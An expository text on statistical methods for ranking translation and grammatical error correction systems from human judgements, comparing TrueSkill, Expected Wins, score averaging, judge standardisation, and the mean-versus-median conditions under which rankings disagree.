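TrueSkill can also treat a contest among several players as a single match, which suits WMT's task of ranking five translations at once. The model assigns each system a performance and requires the performances to follow the observed order. It needs only the four performance differences between neighbours in the ranking, because the order of neighbours determines the order of every other pair. Each difference affects the others, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until the estimates stop changing.

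TrueSkill handles ties among three or more systems only approximately, as Herbrich and colleagues acknowledge. If the first and second systems tie, and the second and third tie, the model treats all three as drawn even if the first and third differ by more than ε.

TrueSkill suits scores that are comparable only within a round. In *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) train a language model under several competing system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before each task. The problems and the model change at every step, so average scores from different steps aren't comparable. The researchers therefore rank the prompts within each step and give the ranking to TrueSkill as one match with many players. When choosing prompts for the next step, they favor a high μ + λσ, where λ is a positive weight, so prompts with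 uncertain ratings get more trials.

Sakaguchi and colleagues compared five-way and two-way matches drawn from WMT's rankings by how often each predicted new judgements correctly. With 400 matches each, the five-way version reached 49.2 per cent and the two-way version 47.9 per cent. But a five-way match contains ten pairwise judgements, so the five-way version had ten times as many. With 400 pairwise judgements each, or only 40 five-way matches, the five-way version fell to 45.9 per cent, while the two-way version stayed at 47.9 per cent. With 6,400 pairwise judgements, both reached 49.5 per cent.

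## Do Expected Wins and TrueSkill give the same ranking?

Expected Wins and TrueSkill give very nearly the same ranking. Researchers have published rankings by both algorithms for one translation contest and one grammatical error correction contest. In both contests, the algorithms agree on which systems came first and last, and no system's rank differs by more than two places. Where the rankings differ, it is hard to tell which is right, because nobody knows the true order of real systems.

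### Testing a method by its predictions

In 2012 the WMT organisers published five rankings of the same English–German systems, each made by a different method, and did not say which one to trust. Such disputes were usually settled by finding a ranking that looked wrong and blaming the method. Hopkins and May objected that a ranking contains too little information to be judged, even when the true order is known. Suppose one system is far better than three others, which are almost equal, and the true order is Terrific, Close 1, Close 2, Close 3. One method returns Terrific, Close 3, Close 1, Close 2, and another returns Close 1, Terrific, Close 2, Close 3. Spearman's rank correlation with the true order, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is 0.4 for the first ranking and 0.8 for the second, although only the second makes a serious mistake, placing Close 1 above a far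 better system.

Hopkins and May proposed to estimate relative ability instead, meaning the probabilities that a random judge, comparing two systems on a random sentence, will prefer the first, prefer the second or have no preference. The kinds of text and judge have to be specified, since a system that translates travel documents well may translate news poorly. Any method that gives these three probabilities can be fitted to some of the judgements and tested on the rest, so a ranking method can be chosen by standard model selection. The ranking then comes from the model that best predicts the held-out judgements.

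They measured prediction by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the outcome that occurred. Perplexity is 1 for perfect prediction and 3 for a model that always assigns each of the three outcomes a probability of one third.

Their own model has almost the same components as TrueSkill, but it separates the variation in a system's translations from the judge's error in perceiving them. In their worked example, one system has an average ability of 0.4 and the other −0.6. Their translations of one sentence have qualities of 0.2 and −0.3, which the judge perceives as 0.35 and −0.42. The perceived gap of 0.77 exceeds the draw margin of 0.5, so the first system wins. The normal distributions of ability all have the same fixed width, and fitting the model takes many passes through the judgements, whereas TrueSkill takes one.

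Hopkins and May compared this Gaussian model with several simpler ones, including three based on each system's overall rates of wins, losses and ties. The Gaussian model predicted best on data from 2010 and 2011, but two of the three win-rate models did practically as well on data from 2012. The organisers had removed the human reference translations from the 2012 comparisons, so no entrant was far better than the others any more. Win rates therefore seem adequate when the systems are of similar quality, but Hopkins and May wrote that a model that works only in that situation "is not one we should rely on".

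### Accuracy on the 2013 judgements

Sakaguchi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Expected Wins, TrueSkill and the Gaussian model, using judgements from all ten language pairs of WMT 2013. They trained each method on between 400 and 6,400 pairwise comparisons, made either by researchers alone or by both researchers and paid crowd workers. They then counted how often each method correctly predicted the outcome (better, worse or equal) of 2,000 other judgements, all by researchers.

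| Training judgements | Number | Expected Wins | Gaussian model | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and crowd | 400 | 0.465 | 0.471 | 0.479 |
| Researchers and crowd | 1,600 | 0.479 | 0.477 | 0.493 |
| Researchers and crowd | 6,400 | 0.487 | 0.490 | 0.495 |
| Researchers only | 400 | 0.460 | 0.463 | 0.484 |
| Researchers only | 1,600 | 0.481 | 0.482 | 0.493 |
| Researchers only | 6,400 | 0.495 | 0.496 | 0.497 |

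All the accuracy figures are low because the methods base their predictions only on which two systems are being compared, not on the sentence. Even always predicting the most common outcome for each pair of systems would be right only 52.5 per cent of the time. TrueSkill leads throughout, but with researchers' judgements its lead over Expected Wins shrinks from 2.4 percentage points at 400 comparisons to 0.2 at 6,400.

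How the methods compare depends on the measure. Expected Wins gives no probability to ties, so Sakaguchi and colleagues could not compute a perplexity for it. Of the other two methods, the Gaussian model had the better perplexity when the training data came from researchers, and the two were about equal on the mixed data. Sakaguchi and colleagues gave priority to accuracy, partly because perplexity did not track it well. But a correct forecast adds the same amount to accuracy whether it was confident or hesitant. Accuracy depends mostly on which system a method favours in each pair, so two methods that order the systems alike will have similar accuracy.

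TrueSkill's lead could come from its model, its choice of training pairs or both. Expected Wins and the Gaussian model were trained on random samples, while TrueSkill selected its own training pairs and concentrated on close matches. Training TrueSkill on a random sample would have separated the two explanations, but Sakaguchi and colleagues did not report such a test.

The choice of pairs can matter. *IRT-based Aggregation Model of Crowdsourced Pairwise Comparisons for Evaluating Machine Translations* (Otani, Nakazawa and colleagues, 2016) used the same 2013 data and found that Expected Wins and the Gaussian model became inaccurate when given only comparisons from rankings that included one fixed baseline system. The main experiment gave these two methods random samples instead, and measured how closely each method's scores matched those TrueSkill produced from the full data. TrueSkill came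 closest, which Otani and colleagues thought unsurprising, since it had produced the target scores and had again chosen its own pairs. For Spanish–English, the average correlation with TrueSkill's full-data scores was 0.90 for Expected Wins and 0.93 for the Gaussian model. When the researchers randomised the decisions of half the judges, these figures fell to 0.76 and 0.77, which nearly closed the gap.

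### Rank ranges and clusters

Two rankings can differ without contradicting each other if the differences lie within the margin of error. Koehn devised the method that WMT adopted for estimating that margin. It uses the bootstrap, a general technique for measuring uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw judgements at random from the collected set, allowing repeats, and compute a ranking from them with Expected Wins.
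2. Do this 1,000 times and record each system's rank every time.
3. For each system, discard the 25 best and 25 worst ranks. The remaining ranks form its rank range.
4. Put systems whose ranges overlap into the same rank cluster.

In the 2012 English–Czech contest, with 13 systems and about 22,000 judgements, this produced six clusters. In French–English, with 15 systems and about 13,000 judgements, only the last system separated from the rest. The other fourteen formed a single cluster, although the first scored 0.626 with a range of 1–3 and the last scored 0.409 with a range of 12–14. Those two plainly differ, but they share a cluster because the ranges of the systems between them overlap in an unbroken sequence. A large cluster therefore means that the ranges leave no gap at which to split it, and is little help in judging whether its top and bottom systems are equally good.

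Koehn checked the ranges on his simulated contests of 15 systems. With 10,000 judgements, the ranges covered 4.6 places and the systems formed 1.8 clusters on average. With 50,000 judgements, the ranges narrowed to 2.9 places and the number of clusters rose to 5.3. The true rank fell outside the range in 2 to 3.4 per cent of cases, within the 5 per cent that the method allows. Separating systems takes far more data than predicting judgements. Hopkins and May found that several of their models were close to their best after about 1,000 comparisons. Koehn estimated that a typical contest of 15 systems needs about 12,000 judgements to show a significant difference in half of the pairs, and about 350,000 to show one in nine tenths of them.

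Sakaguchi and colleagues applied the same idea to TrueSkill on the 2013 French–English contest. They ran it 100 times and dropped each system's two highest and two lowest ranks. TrueSkill needed fewer comparisons than the other two methods to split the thirteen systems into clusters. For TrueSkill, 25,000 comparisons were enough, while WMT used 80,000 to produce its eight clusters.

The saving is useful, but narrow rank ranges show only that a method would return nearly the same ranking again, not that the ranking is correct. Koehn could count wrong ranges because he had set the true order himself, whereas the true order of the real entrants is unknown. TrueSkill also benefits from choosing close matches, since those comparisons decide where one cluster ends and the next begins.

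TrueSkill ranked the French–English systems in almost the same order as WMT's official ranking by Expected Wins. It swapped the second and third systems, whose official scores were 0.604 and 0.591, and the ninth and tenth, with 0.439 and 0.429. The official rank ranges overlapped within each pair. The difference in algorithms may not have caused these swaps, since the official ranking used more than three times as many judgements.

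### Both algorithms on the same judgements

*Human Evaluation of Grammatical Error Correction Systems* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and Gillian, 2015) avoids this problem. The study re-evaluated twelve systems from a 2014 contest, using essays by learners of English, and added the uncorrected text as a thirteenth entrant, INPUT. Eight native speakers ranked up to five different corrections of a sentence at a time. Because many systems had produced identical corrections, the 2,319 rankings yielded 109,098 pairwise judgements, 54 per cent of them ties. The researchers ran Expected Wins and TrueSkill on these judgements.

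| System | Expected Wins score | Place | TrueSkill mean | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMU | 0.628 | 1 | 0.273 | 1 |
| RAC | 0.566 | 2 | 0.114 | 3 |
| CAMB | 0.561 | 3 | 0.182 | 2 |
| CUUI | 0.550 | 4 | 0.105 | 4 |
| POST | 0.539 | 5 | 0.080 | 5 |
| UFC | 0.513 | 6 | −0.041 | 8 |
| PKU | 0.506 | 7 | −0.001 | 6 |
| UMC | 0.495 | 8 | −0.022 | 7 |
| IITB | 0.485 | 9 | −0.055 | 9 |
| SJTU | 0.463 | 10 | −0.074 | 11 |
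| INPUT | 0.456 | 11 | −0.062 | 10 |
| NTHU | 0.437 | 12 | −0.142 | 12 |
| IPN | 0.300 | 13 | −0.358 | 13 |

Seven of the thirteen entrants change place between the two rankings, but only UFC moves two places. Four of the 78 possible pairs are in the opposite order, and the rank correlation is 0.97. The clusters differ more, with four under Expected Wins and six under TrueSkill, because TrueSkill separates CAMB from the three systems below it and NTHU from the large middle group.

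Much of the disagreement seems to come from a single pair, UFC and INPUT (the uncorrected text). UFC made very few changes and correctly fixed only 1.7 per cent of the errors in the essays, so most of its output was identical to INPUT. Nearly all comparisons between the two must therefore have been ties. UFC won 73 per cent of the rest, and Expected Wins gives this win rate as much weight as any other, whereas a handful of decided comparisons has little effect in TrueSkill. If the win rate were 0.5 instead, UFC's Expected Wins score would drop to about 0.494, just below UMC's, and INPUT's would rise to about 0.475, above SJTU's. The two rankings would then agree on everything except RAC and CAMB.

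RAC and CAMB illustrate the weakness that Expected Wins shares with the Borda count. CAMB won 53 per cent of its decided comparisons with RAC and also did better against AMU, the winner. RAC had the higher average because it beat weak systems more often, winning 72 per cent against IPN where CAMB won 66. The direct comparisons also favour TrueSkill's order in two other reversed pairs, PKU over UFC and INPUT over SJTU, while UFC and UMC were even. However, all of these margins are small, and only PKU's is statistically significant even at a lenient level (p ≤ 0.10).

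Changing the judges has a much larger effect than changing the algorithm. Grundkiewicz and colleagues also used Expected Wins to rank the systems separately for each judge. CAMB came first for one judge and eleventh for another. On average, one judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking from the other seven judges.

The researchers chose between the algorithms by testing how well each predicted judgements, as WMT had done in 2014 when it replaced Expected Wins with TrueSkill. They divided the data into 100 parts and predicted each part from the other 99. With ties left out, Expected Wins predicted 58.18 per cent of judgements correctly and TrueSkill 58.15 per cent. When systems in the same cluster counted as a predicted tie, the figures were 40.12 and 39.48 per cent. The researchers therefore used Expected Wins for their final ranking.

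Neither result is a strong reason to prefer one method over the other. The first gap is three judgements in ten thousand. The second test favours whichever method groups more systems together, because more than half of the judgements were ties. Predicting a tie every time would have been right about 54 per cent of the time, well above the accuracy of either method.

In the next large study in the field, *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) collected new judgements of twelve modern systems, two sets of human corrections and the uncorrected text. They computed rankings with both algorithms but published only those from TrueSkill, so readers cannot tell which systems would change place under Expected Wins. They also reprinted the 2015 study's TrueSkill ranking for comparison, although that study had adopted Expected Wins. As Goto and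 colleagues point out, the field's two main human rankings therefore come from different algorithms.

Switching to Expected Wins could easily reorder the systems in ninth to twelfth place, which have published scores between −0.163 and −0.179 and the same rank range. The top two places look secure, because fluent human corrections and GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, have means of 0.992 and 0.743, while the next system has 0.179. Kobayashi and colleagues found larger changes in rank when they kept TrueSkill and changed what the judges assessed. When the judges marked individual edits as valid or invalid instead of ranking whole sentences, the system UEDIN-MS rose from twelfth place to eighth.

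## What does averaging absolute scores assume?

Ranking systems by absolute scores means scoring every output, averaging each system's scores, and sorting the systems by their averages. Averaging adds scores together, so the average is meaningful only if a one-point difference represents the same difference in quality anywhere on the scale and a 70 from one judge means the same as a 70 from another.

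### Averages and pooled counts

Many metrics for grammatical error correction count a system's corrections across the whole test set and compute one figure from the totals, such as precision, the share of proposed corrections that are right, instead of averaging. Suppose two systems each propose ten corrections in a long sentence and one in a short sentence. The first gets eight of the ten right, but its one correction in the short sentence is wrong. The second gets five of the ten right, and its one correction in the short sentence is right.

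Averaging the precision of the two sentences gives the first system 0.40 and the second 0.75. Pooling the counts instead gives 8/11 = 0.73 and 6/11 = 0.55, which reverses the order. Averaging gives every sentence equal weight, whereas pooling gives every correction equal weight, so long sentences with many errors dominate the pooled score. Pooling also avoids the problem that a sentence's precision is undefined when a system proposes no corrections for it.

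### Equal steps on the scale

Many evaluations ask for a rating from 1 to 5, which researchers usually call a Likert rating. The numbers give an order, but averaging them also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Suppose one system receives a 1 and a 5, and another receives two 3s. Both average 3. But if a judge considers an output rated 1 useless and sees little difference among the higher ratings, the five ratings might be worth 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10 to that judge. The first system would then be worth 5 on average and the second 8.

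Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey of 38 papers that used rating scales to evaluate generated text. Of these, 31 treated the steps between ratings as equal, and only one gave a reason. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky analyse averaging with the economic theory of utility, the value a person gets from an outcome. An average rating estimates a system's expected utility, which matches a judge's preferences only if those preferences obey certain axioms. One axiom, independence, requires that a person's preference between two options stay the same when the same thing is mixed into both in equal proportion. Judges can reasonably violate it. If two chatbots both start to give occasional offensive replies, a company may consider both unusable and stop caring which is better, although their averages still differ.

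Even if a judge sees all the steps as equal, rounding can reverse the judge's preference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suppose that the judge has an exact value between 0 and 5 in mind for each text and rounds it up to the next whole number. Here is an invented case with two texts from each system:

| System | Exact values | Average value | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.9, 2.9 | **2.9** | 3, 3 | 3.0 |
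| Y | 2.1, 3.1 | 2.6 | 3, 4 | **3.5** |

The judge prefers X, but Y has the higher average rating. Rounding added 0.1 to X's average and 0.9 to Y's, a difference of 0.8, which is more than X's true lead of 0.3. Rounding adds less than one point, so two systems whose true averages are a full point apart cannot change places. With many texts spread across the scale, it adds about half a point to each system and mostly cancels out. The proof therefore establishes only that reversals are possible, not that they are common. But rounding can reverse small leads, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that new systems often improve only slightly on old ones. On a scale from 0 to 100 the rounding is negligible, but the judge can still treat some one-point steps as larger than others.

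### Asking judges about whole systems

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that no method can combine judgments of single outputs into a preference between systems without making assumptions about the judges. They propose asking judges to compare the systems directly, in a protocol called *system-level probabilistic assessment*. Each judge reads several outputs from two systems and states, from 0 to 100, the chance that one system is better than the other. The researchers average these answers and test whether the mean differs from 50. A judge who cares most about a system's worst output can take that into account.

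Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the protocol on stories by ada, babbage, curie and davinci, four versions of OpenAI's earlier language model GPT-3, listed from smallest to largest. Ninety crowd workers each read 25 stories, five by each model and five by human writers, all for the same five prompts, without knowing which writer was human. They answered five questions about which writer was better and rated each writer's first story from 1 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected workers to prefer each model to the next smaller one and human writers to ada. They expected no preference between human writers and davinci, because an earlier study had found that readers couldn't tell the two apart.

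| Comparison | Expected preference | Average stated chance that the first is better | First writer's lead in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage and ada | babbage | 68.8%* | 0.64* |
| curie and babbage | curie | 63.0%* | 0.32 |
| davinci and curie | davinci | 57.5%* | 0.24 |
| ada and human writers | human writers | 42.0%* | −0.82* |
| human writers and davinci | none | 54.4% | −0.39* |

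An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The stated chances matched all five expectations and the ratings only two.

The case against ratings is weaker than that score suggests. The average ratings put the four models in the expected order, and failed only in that two of the gaps were too small to be significant. The judges also based their stated chances on five stories per writer but rated only one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that their tests were almost certain to detect differences of the observed size, even at a threshold of 0.1 per cent. But tests that sensitive would have found the gaps of 0.32 and 0.24 significant at the 10 per cent threshold the researchers used.

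The low ratings for human writers may also be genuine. The researchers cut short any human story that was longer than the longest machine-written story for the same prompt, and a story that stops early may deserve a lower rating. The stated chances are also hard to reconcile. Judges gave human writers only a 58 per cent chance of being better than ada, the weakest model, but rated them about level with davinci, the strongest.

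The protocol also has drawbacks, some of which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge. It measures how sure judges are that one system is better, but not how much better it is. It needs many judges, because each one gives a single answer per pair of systems, and the number of questions grows with the number of pairs.

### Harsh and lenient judges

Averaging scores from several judges assumes that they use the scale in the same way. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that this assumption is justified if all judges agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same two scores. Translation evaluations can come close to meeting this condition by showing judges a correct and a ruined translation, but story evaluations cannot because there is no single correct story.

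In practice, judges use the scale very differently. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) compared judges from WMT's 2022 contest. In each of six language pairs, the judges had all scored a shared set of about 100 translated segments, mostly single sentences, from 0 to 100. One of the seventeen English–Japanese judges never scored below 52, while most of the others gave some scores under 25. Another placed 98 of 100 scores in three narrow bands near marks on the slider. The median rank correlation between pairs of these judges was only 0.25, so they also disagreed about which translations were better.

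Harsh judges distort a ranking of systems when they score a larger share of some systems' outputs than of others'. Suppose systems A and B are equally good and each has ten outputs. A harsh judge gives an average score of 50, and a lenient judge gives an average of 80. If the harsh judge scores eight of A's outputs and two of B's, and the lenient judge scores the rest, A averages 56 and B averages 74.

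The usual fix, which WMT built into direct assessment, is to standardise each score by subtracting the judge's mean and dividing by the judge's standard deviation, which gives a *z-score*. In the example, both judges' averages become 0, and so do both systems'. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives judges who use a narrow range the same influence as those who use a wide one.

Standardising each judge's scores can magnify trivial differences. One judge in the 2022 data gave every segment a score between 83 and 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, so moving the slider by one point changes the standardised score by about 1.3. A judge whose standard deviation is 20 would have to move it by 26 points to have the same effect. Standardising also preserves the shape of each judge's score distribution, so it cannot make the scores of a judge who uses three values comparable to those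 of a judge who uses forty. It also cannot correct for unequal steps between the points on a judge's scale.

### When standardising removes real differences

A judge's mean depends on the quality of the outputs as well as on the judge's harshness. If one judge scores only A's outputs and another only B's, both systems get a standardised average of 0, however much better A is. Less extreme splits also distort the result. If A's outputs deserve 80 and B's deserve 50, and two equally strict judges divide them eight to two as before, subtracting each judge's mean shrinks the gap between the systems from 30 points to about 19.

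*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) illustrates the effect with four scores. In a set of 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 has a z-score of 0. If a very poor translation replaces one of the 50s, making the set 0, 25, 50 and 75, the z-score of the remaining 50 rises to 0.39. In a set of 25, 50, 75 and 100, it falls to −0.39. A system therefore benefits when its translations are scored alongside bad ones. WMT had hoped to avoid this kind of bias by moving from pairwise comparisons to direct assessment, which became its main method in 2017 after a trial in which the two methods gave similar rankings.

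The bias stays small if every judge sees a similar mix of systems. When WMT's judges scored isolated sentences, almost every task of 100 translations included all the systems. From 2019, judges in many language pairs scored whole documents, because some errors are visible only in context. Each task could then include only some of the systems. In the 2019 English–Lithuanian contest, which had thirteen systems, one system appeared in 51 tasks, and each of the others appeared in only 23 to 31 of those.

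Knowles tested how much this mattered by recalculating 46 rankings from 2018 to 2020. In separate tests, she removed the scores of the lowest-ranked system, the highest-ranked system, and the human translations that judges had scored alongside the systems. If standardising corrected only for the judges, removing one entrant should not change the order of the others.

| Scores removed | Isolated sentences (21 rankings): order changed | Clusters changed | Documents (25 rankings): order changed | Clusters changed |
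|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 | 1 | 18 | 12 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 | 3 | 18 | 10 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 | 1 | 17 | 10 |

Many of the changes were small, such as two neighbours swapping places or two clusters merging, but some affected which system appeared to be significantly better. In the 2020 English–German contest, the systems AFRL and PROMT_NMT shared a cluster. Knowles imitated weaker human translations by dividing their scores by a constant and then standardised all the scores again. The two systems' raw scores stayed the same, but AFRL came out significantly better than PROMT_NMT when she divided by 1.5 and significantly worse when she divided by 2.

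WMT sometimes made the problem worse by standardising each task separately, because one of its tools recorded tasks rather than judges. Two equal scores from the same judge could then become different z-scores. Knowles and Lo found that the rank correlation between a judge's raw and standardised scores was usually above 0.9 but fell as low as 0.76.

They recommend calculating each judge's mean and standard deviation from a calibration set that all the judges score, so that any differences in these statistics must come from the judges. The extra work is modest if each judge does a lot of scoring. The median English–Japanese judge in 2022 scored 800 further segments, so a calibration set of 100 made up about a ninth of that judge's work.

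### One judge for every system

In a pairwise comparison, the judge's leniency cancels out, but differences in taste don't. A judge who dislikes informal language will penalise an informal system whether giving absolute scores or comparing pairs.

With absolute scores, a judge's harshness also affects every system equally if the same judge scores all the systems' outputs for an item. In the earlier example, if the harsh judge and the lenient judge had each scored five outputs from each system, A and B would both average 65 without standardising.

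In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues measured how much it helps to have one judge score all the translations of a document. Professional translators marked errors in translations by fifteen English–German and thirteen English–Chinese systems, and each system's score was its average number of penalty points. Three translators assessed every document, which let the researchers simulate many smaller studies by choosing whose scores to use. They calculated how often a repeat study reproduced the direction of every significant difference in the original. For English–German, using one judge per document roughly doubled this rate compared with assigning translations at random.

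Standardising helped most when the researchers assigned translations at random or gave some judges far more work than others. When one judge scored all the systems' translations of a document and the judges shared the work equally, the gain was usually modest. Riley and colleagues therefore only weakly recommend standardising. They measured whether a ranking is repeatable, and they note that a repeatable ranking can still be wrong.

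Fair averages also require the systems to be scored on the same items, since some documents are harder to translate than others. Lo and Knowles (2023), in *Data Sampling and (In)stability in Machine Translation Evaluation*, isolated the effect of the choice of items by replacing the human judges with automatic metrics, which always give the same output the same score. They compared rankings from the samples WMT had chosen for its judges with rankings from the full test set. When WMT had sampled whole documents separately for each system, the order according to one metric, YiSi-1, changed in 34 of 43 rankings. In simulations that gave all systems the same sample, with passages from each document in proportion to its length, it typically changed in 18. Because the simulations changed both whether systems shared a sample and how passages were chosen, it is unclear how much of the improvement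 came from using the same items.

### What averages offer in return

An average keeps the size of the differences between systems and can show how good the best one is. On the scale in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a translation that scores from 85 to 100 needs little or no proofreading, one from 65 to 80 needs light proofreading, and one from 45 to 60 needs substantial revision. Professional translators marked the errors in English–Japanese translations and then scored them. With three translations on the screen at once, the best of the ten entrants averaged 83 and the worst 65, so a reader can tell roughly how much work each would leave an editor. TrueSkill's means can't be read this way, which is why Zouhar and colleagues prefer plain averages.

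A system's raw average also doesn't change when another system enters the contest, whereas its Expected Wins score does. Standardised scores depend partly on the other systems, and raw scores could too if judges react to the other translations they see. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored about 0.5 points lower on average when a stronger one was on the screen, which is less than most of the gaps between systems. The number of translations on the screen had a larger effect. The system Laniqo averaged 58.0 when judges saw one translation at a time and 68.7 when they saw two. Raw averages from campaigns with different set-ups are therefore not directly comparable.

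Within those limits, other researchers can reuse published scores, because each score applies to a single output on its own. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes how Google Translate's researchers trained an automatic metric on scores from WMT. The direct assessment scores alone covered nearly 50 language pairs and nine years of contests.

Scoring also needs fewer judgements relative to pairwise comparison as the number of systems grows. Ten systems need 10 scores per sentence, while comparing every pair needs 45 judgements. Twenty systems need 20 scores or 190 comparisons. The difference is smaller in practice, because rating algorithms don't need every pair on every sentence, and judges can rank several outputs at once.

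Judges can also score several outputs together, which saves them from rereading the source text. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 seconds with one translation on screen to 53.7 with three, but rose to 59.3 with four. Judges also agreed with each other most when they saw three.

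## When can the two procedures disagree?

For the three translation systems in the earlier example, averaging the scores puts A first and B last, while counting wins puts B first. B often scores slightly higher than A on a sentence, but on one sentence it scores much lower.

| Sentence | B minus A | B minus C | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| 2 | +3 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | +2 | +7 | +5 |
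| 4 | +3 | +8 | +5 |
| 5 | −50 | −20 | +30 |
| **Mean** | **−8** | **−0.4** | **+7.6** |
| **Median** | **+2** | **+4** | **+5** |

B gains ten points on A over the first four sentences and loses fifty on the fifth, which leaves its average 8 points behind.

Suppose the judge had given B's fifth translation 59 instead of 40. B would still score below A (90) and C (60), so every pairwise result would stay the same. But B's mean would rise from 67 to 70.8, moving B from last place to second. With the other scores fixed, B's mean can be anywhere from 59 to just under 71 without changing any pairwise result.

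### The mean and the median of the differences

Peyrard and colleagues state that, for two systems, averaging ranks a system higher if the mean of the per-item differences is in its favour, and counting wins ranks it higher if the median difference is in its favour. This is because the mean of the differences equals the difference between the two means, while the median is above zero when the system won more than half of the items. Between B and A, the mean difference is −8 and the median is +2, so the procedures disagree. Between A and C, both are positive, so the procedures agree.

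Ranking the systems by median score would put A (75) above B (73), although B wins four of the five sentences and the median of the per-sentence differences therefore favors B. A system's median, like its mean, does not depend on which sentence received which score. If B had received the same five scores in the order 78, 62, 40, 82, 73, its mean and median would not change, but A would win four of the five sentences.

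### When the two must agree

The procedures agree on two systems whenever the mean and the median of the differences have the same sign. This happens if one system wins every item. It also happens if all the differences have the same size, as when each answer is either right or wrong. Every item then contributes +1, 0 or −1, and the mean difference is the number of wins minus the number of losses, divided by the number of items.

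A more general condition is that the differences are symmetric about their mean. For example, the differences −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 are symmetric about 3, because each difference above 3 has a partner equally far below it, so 3 is both the mean and the median. If the mean is above zero, at most one difference in each such pair can be a loss, so the system with the higher average wins at least as often as it loses. The two systems can still tie on wins, as when differences of −1 and +3 average +1 but give one win each.

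If scores varied normally around each system's strength, as Thurstone's model and TrueSkill assume, the differences between two systems' scores would be symmetric, and the two procedures would always agree given enough items. If they still disagree on a large test set, that is a sign that the scores do not fit this assumption.

The two procedures must also agree when the mean difference between two systems is larger than the standard deviation of the differences, because the mean and median of any set of numbers are never more than one standard deviation apart. For B and A, the mean difference is 8 and the standard deviation is 21, so agreement is not guaranteed. Competitive systems will rarely meet this condition, because their mean difference is usually small compared with how much the difference varies from sentence to sentence.

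### Changing the scale

Multiplying every score by ten, or adding five to all of them, changes neither ranking. But a change that affects some sentences more than others can reorder the averages without changing the wins, as long as the order on each sentence stays the same. If the judge had marked the fifth sentence out of 10 instead of 100, its scores would be 9 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C. The averages would then be 58.8 for A, 59.8 for B and 56.6 for C. This gives the order B, A, C, which matches the order by wins, although the judge's opinion of every translation is unchanged.

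Benchmarks that combine several tasks often mix scales, because each task has its own metric. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example with three systems and six tasks, in which lower scores are better. Scores run from 10 to 15 on one task and never exceed 5 on the others. Averaging the scores puts the systems in the same order as that one task does, while adding up each system's ranks on the six tasks gives the reverse order. Putting every metric on a common scale before averaging would help, but Colombo and colleagues argue that it would still not account for how difficult each task is.

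They also simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order of the systems on some of the tasks. Ranking by average score put more than three quarters of the pairs in the wrong order once 2 to 5 tasks were reversed, depending on how far apart the systems were. A method that added up ranks, first within each task and then across tasks, did so only once 10 or 11 were reversed. The simulation put averaging at a disadvantage, because the reversed tasks placed neighbouring systems further apart than the other tasks did and so had more weight in the average.

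Human judges usually score every sentence on the same scale, but sentences whose scores are more spread out still affect an average more. In the A, B, C example, the scores for sentence 1 span 4 points and those for sentence 5 span 50.

### Rare large failures

Peyrard and colleagues think that the result on one sentence should not outweigh the results on four. They consider a test set of mostly easy items, where one system does slightly worse than another on the easy items but much better on the few hard ones, and so wins fewer comparisons. They argue that if hard items matter more, the test set should contain more of them. In their view, anyone who trusts the average over the count of wins must believe that the better system does worse on most items, and should improve the test set or the metric instead.

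This is a good answer when the test set has too few hard items, but not when the errors are rare and severe. A count of wins can reflect how often one system is worse than another, but not how much harm its errors do. Suppose a hospital wants to translate instructions for patients. One system reads slightly better in 99 sentences out of 100, but in the remaining one it leaves out the "not" in "do not take with alcohol". The test set may already match the hospital's documents. For the safer system to win the count, more than half of the sentences would have to be of the dangerous kind, and the test set would then no longer resemble the documents.

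Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, noted that when an algorithm's results are averaged over several data sets, total failure on one can outweigh fair results on most of the others. Demšar accepted that researchers may sometimes want this, but thought that they generally prefer algorithms that do well on as many problems as possible.

Peyrard and colleagues also ran 2,880 simulated evaluations. Without outliers, and with only one type of item, averaging and the Bradley-Terry model recovered the true order equally well. When up to 2.5 per cent of the items were outliers, averaging did worse but Bradley-Terry did not. They made the outliers by shuffling the systems' scores on those items, so every outlier was a measurement error and ignoring it was correct. The simulation therefore supports counting wins when large gaps come from careless judges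 or faulty metrics, but it did not test large gaps that come from bad translations. Whether B should lose its lead because of the fifth sentence depends on whether the 40 was a fair score or a mistake with the slider.

Averaging can also hide severe errors. On a scale from 0 to 100, one ruined translation in a thousand lowers the average by at most 0.1 points. A system that ruins one translation but is one point better on the other 999 sentences still ranks first under both procedures. To catch such errors, an evaluation has to penalize them much more heavily or count them separately.

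*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean as a compromise between the mean and the median. It concerns algorithms that learn by trial and error, which are often tested on sets of video games. A few games with extreme scores can dominate the mean, while an algorithm could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing the median. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so it still hides failures that affect less than a quarter of the scores. A similar trim in the A, B, C example, leaving out each system's best and worst score, gives averages of 75, 71 and 68 and a third order, A, B, C.

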